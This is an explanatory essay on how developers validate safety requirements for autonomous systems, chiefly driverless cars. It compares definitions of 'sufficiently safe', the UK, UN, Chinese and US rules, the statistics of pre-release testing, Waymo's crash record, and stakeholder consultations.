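# Validating safety requirements for autonomous systems: who decides what is safe enough, and what simulation can show

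## What validating a safety requirement means

Safety requirements are statements of how a machine must behave so that it does not hurt anyone. To validate them, developers need grounds for thinking that a machine that met them all would be safe enough in the places where it will work. Validation is also necessary for lifts and aircraft, but it is harder for autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars and insulin pumps that adjust a patient's dose by themselves.

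A driverless car may be required to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to have time to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of a requirement that exists to prevent rear-end collisions. Engineers verify that the car keeps this distance through track tests, driving data and analysis of its software. They validate the requirement by judging whether a car that kept the distance would be safe enough. Even a perfect test record can't settle that, because the tests only check whether the car meets the requirement, not whether the requirement is right. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* defines verification as “the evaluation of compliance to a specification” and validation as “the evaluation of the correctness of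 a specification”.

The Body of Knowledge is an online guide to what developers of robots and autonomous systems should be able to demonstrate before anyone relies on their products. Its item 1.3.1, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Validation of safety requirements*, requires developers to show that their safety requirements are “a sufficient specification of safe behaviour” for the environment and scenarios of use they have defined. Its three sentences of practical guidance state that stakeholders may have different views on what is sufficiently safe, so it is often important to involve a range of them, and that simulation can help to illustrate the specified behaviour. The guidance identifies two of the hard parts of validation but gives almost no detail on how to do them.

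### What has to follow from what

"Sufficient" has a fairly exact meaning in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a program is for. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out much of that meaning in the 1990s, and their best-known example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes a zoo with a computer-controlled turnstile. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants anybody who has paid to be able to enter. Both requirements are about entries, which the computer cannot detect. It receives one signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Whatever the program does, a visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given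 these two facts about the turnstile, a rule about when to lock and unlock is enough to keep out people who haven't paid. Jackson and Zave assume that a lock stops the barrier only if lock and unlock signals alternate, because nobody has told them what the mechanism does otherwise, and it might break.

The general pattern is a logical implication:

$$D,\; S \models G$$

Here D stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification (what the machine does at its boundary with the world) and G for the goal, the state of the world that people want. The formula means that whenever D and S are both true, G is also true. Jackson and Zave call G the "requirement", which can confuse readers from safety engineering. A safety requirement, meaning a statement of how the whole system must behave as seen from outside, corresponds to S. The safety goal it serves, such as no rear-end collisions,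 is G.

van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls this implication a satisfaction argument and adds two refinements. One is to split D into laws of nature, which nobody can negotiate, and assumptions, which are likely to hold but may not. “Drivers press the accelerator when they want to move off” is an assumption. The other is that all the statements must be consistent with one another. This sounds like a formality, but contradictory premises imply anything at all, including that the system is safe. At the University of Waterloo the pattern goes by the name “Zave–Jackson Validation Formula” in the course that produced Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

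Verification shows that S is true of the machine. Other work has to establish that D is true, that G is the right goal, and that G follows from S and D. Writers classify the last of these checks differently. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) counts the step from specification to goal as verification and keeps "validation" for whether the analysts have found all the relevant goals and facts. York's wording, the correctness of a specification, makes the step part of validation. Doing the check matters more than what it is called, because testing the finished product against S does not show that G follows.

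### A false premise about grip

In the braking example, the goal is that the car does not hit the vehicle ahead. Suppose the specification requires the car to keep a set gap for each speed and to brake fully within half a second of the other vehicle braking. One fact about the environment is that the road always has enough grip for full braking to slow the car by at least 8 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car then stops within 25 metres of the point where full braking begins.

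On ice the same brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would need 100 metres to stop. If the vehicle ahead has stopped hard on dry asphalt and the ice begins just behind it, the car may well hit it. The car would still have met every requirement, because it kept the gap and braked on time, and a verification team checking the logs would find nothing wrong. Because the premise about grip was false, meeting the requirements did not guarantee the goal.

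The version in Hawkins and colleagues' guidance hides the premise in the word “sufficient”, since a car that hits the vehicle ahead has by definition not kept a sufficient distance. The premise becomes clear only when someone specifies the distance in metres, which requires figures for both vehicles' braking and the road's friction. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to validate those figures and record them with the rest of the safety argument.

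Choosing cautious figures only partly solves the problem. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines a published rule for following distance and finds that changes in the environment can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle obeys the rule. Friction depends on the tyres as well as the road. Some tyre materials grip so well that the vehicle ahead could stop harder than expected, and the strength of its driver's leg also makes a difference. If the rule assumed the worst about all of these factors, the car would always leave a gap long enough for an icy hill, and few people would want to use it on a flat, dry road. The paper suggests dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, each with its own strict limits. Safety then still depends on the assumption that the car has recognised which region it is in, but that assumption is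 easier to examine.

A premise can also be false because of something that seems unrelated to the problem. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so the handbrake could release when the driver does not intend to move. Van Lamsweerde recommends negating each doubtful premise and searching for circumstances that would make the negation true, until experts can judge how likely and how serious each circumstance is.

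The standard example, which textbooks simplify, is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind in September 1993. Its spoilers, wing panels that help it stop after touchdown, would extend only once weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, or once the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone. According to the official report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), the right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers came on only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

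Van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers may have relied on a wrong premise, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This fails when tyres slide on a film of water. The investigators found aquaplaning, fully developed on the last stretch of runway, but the nine-second delay is more simply explained by the left gear not yet having taken any real weight. So the first premise to fail was that an aircraft on the runway rests on both its legs. The braking logic worked as specified throughout, and it was not the only cause, because the approach was also about 20 knots faster than recommended.

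### What people fill in for themselves

A false premise can make any machine fail, but conventional systems often rely on a human operator to deal with whatever their designers did not anticipate, as Hawkins and colleagues observe. For example, a driver who has been told to keep a safe distance will drop back on ice without further instructions. An autonomous system has to deal with such situations alone. By the University of York's definitions, a kettle that switches itself off at the boil is automatic but hardly autonomous. York prefers to reserve "autonomous" for systems that work in open environments, with a very large range of options and considerable uncertainty about what is going on. In such environments, nobody can list all the facts that D is supposed to contain.

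In *Mind the Gaps* (2019), Burton, Habli and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They give three causes. The environment is too complex and changeable to describe in full. The system itself is complex and may keep changing as it learns. The system also takes over decisions that used to require human interpretation, ethical judgement and lawful behaviour.

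In one example, an obstacle blocks a car's lane on a road with a solid centre line. Other drivers may expect the car to cross the line and keep traffic moving, so if it obeys the rule, it risks being hit from behind. The requirement "obey traffic law" can therefore create a hazard, though it sounds safe. A human driver would use judgement here, but for an autonomous car someone has to specify when crossing is acceptable, how far ahead the road must be clear and how long to wait first.

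The medical example in the same paper is more troubling because the missing information is so ordinary. AI Clinician is an experimental system that advises intensive care doctors on treating sepsis. It uses 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It relies solely on the electronic record and does not account for the patient's history. Patients also lose fluid in ways that nobody can record electronically. The system could therefore recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. The intention was to cure the patient, but the specification was to take actions that probably lead to higher-scoring states, so the system can meet the specification without serving the intention when the record omits something a doctor would notice.

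Machine learning lets engineers train a system on examples of behaviour that they could not spell out as rules. Burton and colleagues argue that this does not remove the difficulty, because instead of deriving a specification, the engineers have to show that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody has fully written down.

In practice, developers limit what the system has to do. They confine a car to certain stretches of motorway in good weather and forbid it to overtake, or they keep it inside a small area of a city for which they have detailed maps. This works, but the system loses some of the usefulness it was built for. Having a person make the final decision is a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least in the sepsis case, where Burton and colleagues expect that busy doctors may stop questioning the advice.

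McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes can be kept but need additions, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy likewise expects, in its parent objective *Defining safety requirements*, that developers will in most cases specify requirements in essentially standard ways. That is probably right about how to phrase a requirement, but it doesn't help much in deciding what the requirement should contain. Hawkins and colleagues also concede that some of the information behind any high-level requirement will always stay implicit.

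### The working vocabulary and the order of the work

The operating context is the defined environment in which the system will act by itself, the capabilities it will use there, and the scenarios it will meet. For road vehicles, engineers call the environment the operational design domain (ODD). Defining the context fixes where the premises in D must hold. Easterbrook gives the example of a password lock, which may work well in an office but fail in a care home whose residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them. The level of detail also matters. A description of an office that lists “walls” but omits that some are translucent is of little use for a robot whose laser sensor cannot detect translucent walls.

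A hazardous scenario is a situation in which the system's decision could lead to harm. Hawkins and colleagues describe each one by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For example, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right, and the car enters. Carrying on as before also counts as a decision, so an insulin pump that holds its rate steady while the patient's blood sugar rises has made a dangerous decision.

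The safe operating concept combines the definition of "sufficiently safe", the safety requirements for the whole system and any fallback limits on its operation. The requirements describe externally visible behaviour, so a rule about following distance applies to the car rather than to its braking system. Some requirements are less mechanical, such as one that an insulin pump's alarms in intensive care shall not needlessly distract nurses from their other tasks. A fallback limit might let a shuttle bus that has lost its long-range sensors carry its passengers to a safe place, but only at low speed.

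A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins and colleagues propose a safety case that includes, for each hazardous scenario, a claim that the risk is sufficiently mitigated if the system meets the safe operating concept. This conditional claim is the Zave–Jackson implication again. Evidence that the system meets the concept belongs in another part of the case. If the conditional claim is wrong, that evidence shows only that the system will behave as planned.

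Once developers have described the operating context, the work runs in roughly the following order, with returns to earlier steps whenever a later one turns up something new:

1. Choose a definition of “sufficiently safe” and justify it.
2. Find out where developers, regulators, users and bystanders disagree about it.
3. Reach a decision and record the reasons, including any disagreement that remains.
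4. Check the requirements against the hazardous scenarios.
5. Put numbers on words such as “sufficient”.
6. Show people the specified behaviour in simulation.
7. Judge whether the simulation is close enough to the real world to believe.

Hawkins and colleagues treat the choice of definition as outside the scope of their guidance and assume that an acceptable one already exists. Anyone who follows their procedure therefore needs a definition from elsewhere before checking can begin.

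## Choosing a definition of "sufficiently safe"

The safety requirements for an autonomous system have to guarantee that it is "sufficiently safe", and definitions of that term differ in kind as well as in strictness. Some limit total harm, or compare it with the harm that people cause doing the same job. Others require the developer to reduce each danger as far as is reasonable. The same car can meet one definition and fail another, so the definition has to be chosen before any checking begins.

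### Reasonable precautions

Britain's general rule for hazardous work is that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Whoever creates a risk has to keep adding precautions until the next one would take far more money or trouble than the reduction in risk justifies. The rule needs no statistics about human operators, so it suits machines that do jobs no person has done before. It can also require improvements to a product that is already good. If a cheap sensor would stop a care robot from trapping people's fingers, the developer has to fit it, even if human carers trap more fingers than the robot does.

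ALARP's weakness is that it doesn't set a level of safety. A developer can truthfully say that no further risk reduction is practicable and still have a machine that hurts a lot of people. British regulators deal with this by treating risks above a certain limit as intolerable, whatever it costs to reduce them, but somebody has to choose that limit, which takes a second definition of "sufficiently safe".

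In the United States and the European Union, the usual test is the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, say that American regulators applying this test consider, among other things, how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether a safer design was available. They think the test is closer to ALARP than it looks, because both depend on how much risk reduction counts as reasonable, and because regulators apply both to particular defects rather than to the overall rate of harm. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, mostly uses the test to pursue recalls. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled cars because they rolled through stop signs, regardless of their overall crash record. The test is much less useful for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to release,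 because the result depends heavily on who judges what is unreasonable.

### Fixed targets and human benchmarks

A numerical target leaves less room for argument. The clearest example is SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method for drones published by JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities. SORA aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. In simplified form, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is the rate at which the drone goes out of control, multiplied by the average number of people in the area where its crash would kill.

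Suppose a crash would kill anyone within an area of 10 square metres, and the drone flies over a district with 1,000 people per square kilometre. The lethal area would contain 0.01 people on average, so to meet a target of one death per million flight hours, the drone may go out of control at most once in 10,000 hours. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, once in 100 hours would be acceptable. SORA sorts flights into classes instead of repeating this calculation each time, but it uses the same logic to turn a goal about deaths into a requirement on the drone. That requirement depends on an assumption about how many people are below, which a crowd leaving a football match could make false even if the drone has no fault. The target also doesn't limit how unevenly the risk is distributed.

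For cars, the most familiar definition is that the machine should do less harm overall than human drivers do, which specialists call a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen trace the term to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems could be justified only if they promised to reduce harm compared with human driving. The German car industry in particular has adopted the definition. The argument for it is that if the machine injures fewer people, each year of delay means injuries that the machine would have prevented. But the comparison is usually with all drivers, including the drunk and the exhausted, and with all their cars, including old ones without automatic brakes.

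The careful and competent driver is a stricter standard because it excludes bad driving. It is also familiar, since driving examiners and courts already judge people by something like it. But it can refer either to how a car behaves or to how many people it injures. The robotaxi company Waymo has compared its software's behavior in simulated conflicts with that of a reference driver model, which represents a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. There is no matching crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, and a person's attention can change from one mile to the next.

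### Fault and fairness

In their 2022 joint report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards for automated vehicles: a careful human driver, an average human driver, and a human driver who does not cause a fault accident. The fault standard has some appeal for developers, who control what their own car does but not what other people do. It also fits rules that engineers can write down, such as a minimum following distance.

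Counting only the crashes that are the machine's fault can reward bad driving. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake for no visible reason, so that other cars rear-end them twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars. The driver behind would normally be legally at fault, so the fleet would have a clean record even though people were hurt. They also describe a case based on a real robotaxi crash in 2022. The robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding vehicle because it predicted that the other driver would turn off, then stopped in that driver's lane when the prediction proved wrong. The other driver may have been more at fault, but a cautious person would have waited. Koopman and Widen therefore want two comparisons with human drivers, one for crashes that are the machine's fault and one for all crashes.

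A rule that no group should end up worse off addresses who gets hurt. In 2020 a European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls. Pedestrians have a good claim to this protection because they gain little from someone else's driverless car and never agreed to the risk. But it is hard to decide what counts as a group. With enough small groups, at least one will look worse off by chance, and a strict version of the rule could then block almost any system.

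### One system, different verdicts

An invented example shows how much the conclusions from these definitions can differ. Over the same distance, average drivers injure 100 people, including 10 pedestrians. Careful and competent drivers injure 60, including 6 pedestrians. An automated system injures 50, including 12 pedestrians.

| Definition | What the system would need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Fewer than 100 injuries | Passes with 50 |
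| As safe as careful and competent drivers | No more than 60 injuries | Passes with 50 |
| Ten times fewer injuries than average drivers | No more than 10 injuries | Fails with 50 |
| No group worse off than with average drivers | No more than 10 injured pedestrians and 90 others | Fails with 12 pedestrians (and 38 others) |
| No at-fault crashes | None of the injuries caused by the system's own fault | The totals don't show this |
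| ALARP or absence of unreasonable risk | No reasonable way left to prevent more of the injuries | The totals don't show this |

The system halves the total number of injuries and causes fewer than even careful drivers do, but it injures more pedestrians than average drivers do and twice as many as careful ones. Some people want about a tenfold improvement before they will accept a machine. For the last two rows, someone would have to examine how the injuries happened. If most of the 12 pedestrians were crossing at night and a better camera would have detected them, the system fails ALARP despite passing both overall comparisons.

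The table treats the figures as long-run rates. If they were counts from a single trial, they would support much weaker conclusions. A count of 12 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true figure anywhere from about 6 to 21, so the trial couldn't show whether pedestrians were worse off. A count of 50 is compatible with anything from about 37 to 66, which is clearly better than the average drivers' 100 but not clearly better than the careful drivers' 60. Testing against a stricter benchmark, or for a smaller group, therefore takes more driving.

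### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of these definitions. Before a car may drive itself on British roads without anyone monitoring it, the Transport Secretary must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally, and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the government to write those principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads will be safer with these vehicles than without them.

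The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the minimum level of safety at that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. Its ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government expects that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This inference is the step from specification to goal in Jackson and Zave's turnstile example. The consultation offers some evidence for it, chiefly Waymo's crash record in America, but relies on yearly monitoring to check whether it holds once the vehicles are in use.

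The draft's principle on fairness is weaker than the text that introduces it. The consultation says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the sixth principle says vehicles should avoid only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. In the invented example, pedestrian injuries rise from 10 to 12 while all other injuries fall from 90 to 38, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the increase is disproportionate.

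The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically meaningful results. Crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, so even the human benchmark is uncertain in places. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

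The main international text is the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries adopted it on 24 June 2026 in two votes under two agreements (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has the same technical rules without that mutual recognition. UN News (2026) reported that the regulation would take effect about a month after the vote, but the secretary of the UN working party behind it expected January 2027, which fits the British government's estimate of early 2027.

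The draft regulation quoted in the British consultation requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, "as a general concept". Manufacturers must also give evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Both requirements leave much to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it defined a competent and careful driver. It could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination. The guidance would not presume any approach to be better than another, so two manufacturers could meet the same requirement using different safety thresholds.

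China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to cars that drive themselves in certain conditions but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and to cars that need no human input within a designated environment (Level 4). China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the standard's benchmark is a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task, and that the system must also avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. Before the standard was approved, Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported that it would cover the core of the UN rules and add a uniform set of test scenarios. Uniform tests make cars easier to compare, but passing them shows only how a car handles the scenarios officials chose.

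The United States does not approve road vehicles before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, steps in later if it finds a dangerous defect. This may change for automated cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that in July 2026 NHTSA was planning to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". That would make verification simpler, but it would not settle whether a vehicle that met the requirements was safe enough.

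### What anyone can test before release

Definitions that count deaths or injuries run into a problem with rare events. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a single failure of some kind. If the true failure rate is *F* per mile, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-F)^n$, which is close to $e^{-Fn}$ when *F* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *Fn* is about 3. After a clean run, one can therefore be 95% confident that

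$$F < \frac{3}{n}$$

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

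A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, so it must drive more miles to demonstrate its safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet about as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, showing that it was safer would take about 5 billion miles, and even then the data would have only a 50% chance of revealing the difference. By their formula, raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

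These figures date from when Google's whole test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Companies have since driven far more, but the formula hasn't changed, and the safer a system is, the more miles it still takes to demonstrate its safety.

Before release, then, nobody can directly show that a new car will kill fewer people than average drivers do, or fewer than careful drivers do. A rule about separate groups is even harder to check, because each group has fewer crashes to count. Developers can use simulation to predict these outcomes, but the predictions are only as good as the simulation. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the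 other driver.

Developers can directly test how a car behaves, on a track or in simulation, such as whether it slows for a cyclist on a roundabout or stops for a school bus. This is why regulators who adopt the careful and competent driver standard tend to turn it into specific behaviours. Developers can also argue for ALARP or the absence of unreasonable risk before release, by listing the known dangers and explaining why further precautions would be unreasonable. The result is a judgement that other people can examine, rather than a measurement. If the standard is based on fault, tests can show that a car obeys the rules in the situations tested, but no finite number of tests can show that it will never cause a crash.

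The drone target falls in between. If the calculation allows one loss of control in 10,000 hours, the 3/*n* rule requires 30,000 hours without one, which a fleet of small drones could fly. Over a dense city, the permitted rate might be one in a million hours, and the operator would need 3 million hours without a loss of control.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares them with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death, or about 3 such serious crashes instead of the 58 expected from human drivers. They were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer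 that injured motorcyclists.

Differences this large don't depend on small choices of method. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries, so counting any unreported crashes would increase its advantage. It weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot yet adjust for the time of day, and the comparison leaves out motorways. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as analysts pointed out to Quartz (2026), so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

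Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths, which are still too rare to support one. Even if nobody had died in those 271 million miles, they would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it is no worse than American drivers were in 2013.

The benchmark is also the average driver, whereas British law sets the standard at a careful one. If careful drivers had 40% fewer injuries than average, as in the invented example, an 82% reduction would easily meet that standard. Nobody knows the real percentage, but it would have to exceed 82% to change the conclusion.

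Waymo could collect these figures only because its driverless cars were already on public roads, so the figures could not have justified the original release. Waymo uses them as a check after release, and bases its claim that a new version is "safe enough" on a safety case it completes before release. The record gives some reason to trust that process, but it includes no miles driven by the next version of the software.

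### Koopman's objections to averages

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has repeatedly criticized the use of positive risk balance as the only criterion. Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but deny that this is enough. The data now available supports some of their reasons better than others.

Koopman and Widen doubt that comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is fair. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so a robotaxi that keeps to easy streets could have a low death rate without driving well. New cars also come with safety equipment that many older cars lack. If automatic emergency braking prevents more crashes than the self-driving software causes, there are fewer crashes overall even though the software has made the car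 less safe. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, although their cars still did much better than the national fleet.

Both points have reasonable answers in Waymo's case. The benchmark comes from the same areas, and a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of drivers in general and drivers of recent car models. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newer cars, so newer equipment explains very little of the gap. A company with a 10% advantage would have much more trouble answering the same objections.

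Waymo's data also provide little support for the worry about blame. They include crashes regardless of fault, and rear-end injury crashes were down by 48%. That is the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash Waymo lists, which fits the idea that human drivers sometimes misjudge what a robotaxi will do. But it is still a reduction, far from the doubling that Koopman and Widen imagined.

Koopman and Widen make a stronger argument about patterns of harm. They ask what the public would think if automated cars halved road deaths but every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus. The example is deliberately extreme, but by July 2026 Waymo was under scrutiny because its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, as Claims Journal reported. The company had also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through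 construction zones at speed. None of this required evidence of a bad overall crash rate, and Waymo's wasn't bad. Koopman and Widen compare this with how courts treat human drivers, who are not excused for running a red light and killing someone even if they have saved many lives.

They also point out that cars in a fleet tend to make the same mistakes. A faulty update or a large power cut could affect hundreds of them on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make errors independently. This is the hardest objection to answer with crash statistics, because the usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent. A long safe record also gives little assurance that the next update will be free of faults. As precautions, developers can test each version before release and send it to a few cars first, but an average crash rate would not show whether a company had done so.

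Koopman and Widen conclude that a car should meet six criteria together:

- less harm overall than human drivers, in a like-for-like comparison
- no net transfer of risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups
- almost no driving that would count as negligent in a person
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards
- no unreasonable risk in any particular behaviour
- attention to ethical matters such as who is accountable for a crash

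The main objection to such a list is that it would lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves argued in a 2017 RAND Corporation report that society should not wait for nearly perfect vehicles, because releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more deaths in the long run than waiting for much safer ones. Waymo uses the same argument. It is strongest when the alternative is years of ordinary driving, and weaker when a developer could fix the problem in a few weeks. In the invented example, each time people rather than the system drive that distance, 52 more non-pedestrians and 2 fewer pedestrians are injured. A long delay to protect those two pedestrians would be hard to defend, but so would a release that ignored them if a lower speed near crossings would have kept them safe.

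## What stakeholders disagree about

British law reformers and officials have asked people several times how safe a driverless car should be, and have published the answers in some detail. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission held a consultation between December 2020 and March 2021. The Department for Transport followed with one in 2022 and a call for evidence in 2025, then commissioned public workshops, whose results came out in March 2026. A further consultation, on the draft safety principles, closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline given in the department's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

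The totals from these exercises combine three kinds of disagreement. The first is about facts, such as whether a strict standard would delay driverless cars by one year or ten, and evidence could settle it. The second is about values, such as whether protecting pedestrians is worth the delay. More data won't settle that, so someone with the authority to choose has to decide. The third is about language. Two people may want the same car but understand the word "careful" differently, so they need a definition.

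### How much safer

During the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's project, nobody argued that the economic or social benefits of driverless cars would justify more road injuries, but respondents disagreed about how safe the cars should be. The commissions' third consultation paper drew 117 responses, which the Law Commission's *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3* lists by name. The commissions counted 89 answers to their question about three possible standards. Twenty-four respondents preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred "as safe as a competent and careful human driver", and 5 chose the standard of a driver who does not cause a fault accident. The other 38, the largest group, wanted a modified version of one of these or something else.

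Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, and the British motor industry's trade body were among those who favoured requiring vehicles to be safer than the average driver. Insurers such as Direct Line preferred the standard of a careful driver, partly because early accidents might put customers off. Some respondents proposed a percentage. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested starting at about 5% safer than human drivers and asking for another 5% every other year. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre, which Reimer's schedule would take 28 years to reach if his steps are percentage points. Transport for London considered all three standards too low because it aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from its network by 2041.

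In 2022 the government proposed a single standard, equivalence to a competent and careful driver, and asked an open question about it. Officials judged 56% of the 66 usable responses to be supportive, 39% opposed and 5% neutral, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024). Among organisations, 73% were supportive, which implies that only about a third of individuals were. Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, others objected because they took the phrase to mean something less demanding than the government intended, and none thought the standard too strict.

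The 2025 *Automated vehicles* call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Safety and road user groups sent 11, insurers 9, developers or manufacturers 7, and trade bodies 7. No disability group or academic institution responded. A number of respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low. Some thought it implied that the government accepted the current number of deaths. Others called it unambitious for machines that don't get distracted and can detect more than people can, and others expected the public to want a clear improvement.

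In its response to the *Automated vehicles* call for evidence, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) described the careful and competent driver as "a floor, not a ceiling", because even good drivers have momentary lapses. It wanted automated vehicles to be measurably safer than the safest and most competent human drivers, though it did not ask for perfection.

Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or a way to measure it. A higher standard would also go beyond the United Nations regulation. Other respondents expected longer checks before release, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market.

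Some of this dispute may be only about what to call the same driving behaviour. When asked what a higher standard would look like, respondents listed earlier detection of hazards, obedience to traffic rules and courtesy to other road users. Officials point out in the June 2026 *Automated vehicles* consultation that many of these behaviours also appeared in descriptions of careful and competent driving. But a definition alone would not satisfy RoSPA's demand that automated vehicles outperform the best drivers.

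### Why people ask for a large margin

Surveys suggest that many people want a much bigger improvement than the 5 or 10% that some experts proposed. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, either from self-driving cars or from human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate both equally. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. People will evidently tolerate much more risk than they would be comfortable with, so a survey's result depends heavily on which of the two levels it measures.

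In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) draw on three studies with 4,566 participants to attribute high safety demands for self-driving cars to two biases. People distrust decisions made by algorithms, and they tend to believe that they drive better than average, so a car that only matches the average driver seems less safe to them than their own driving.

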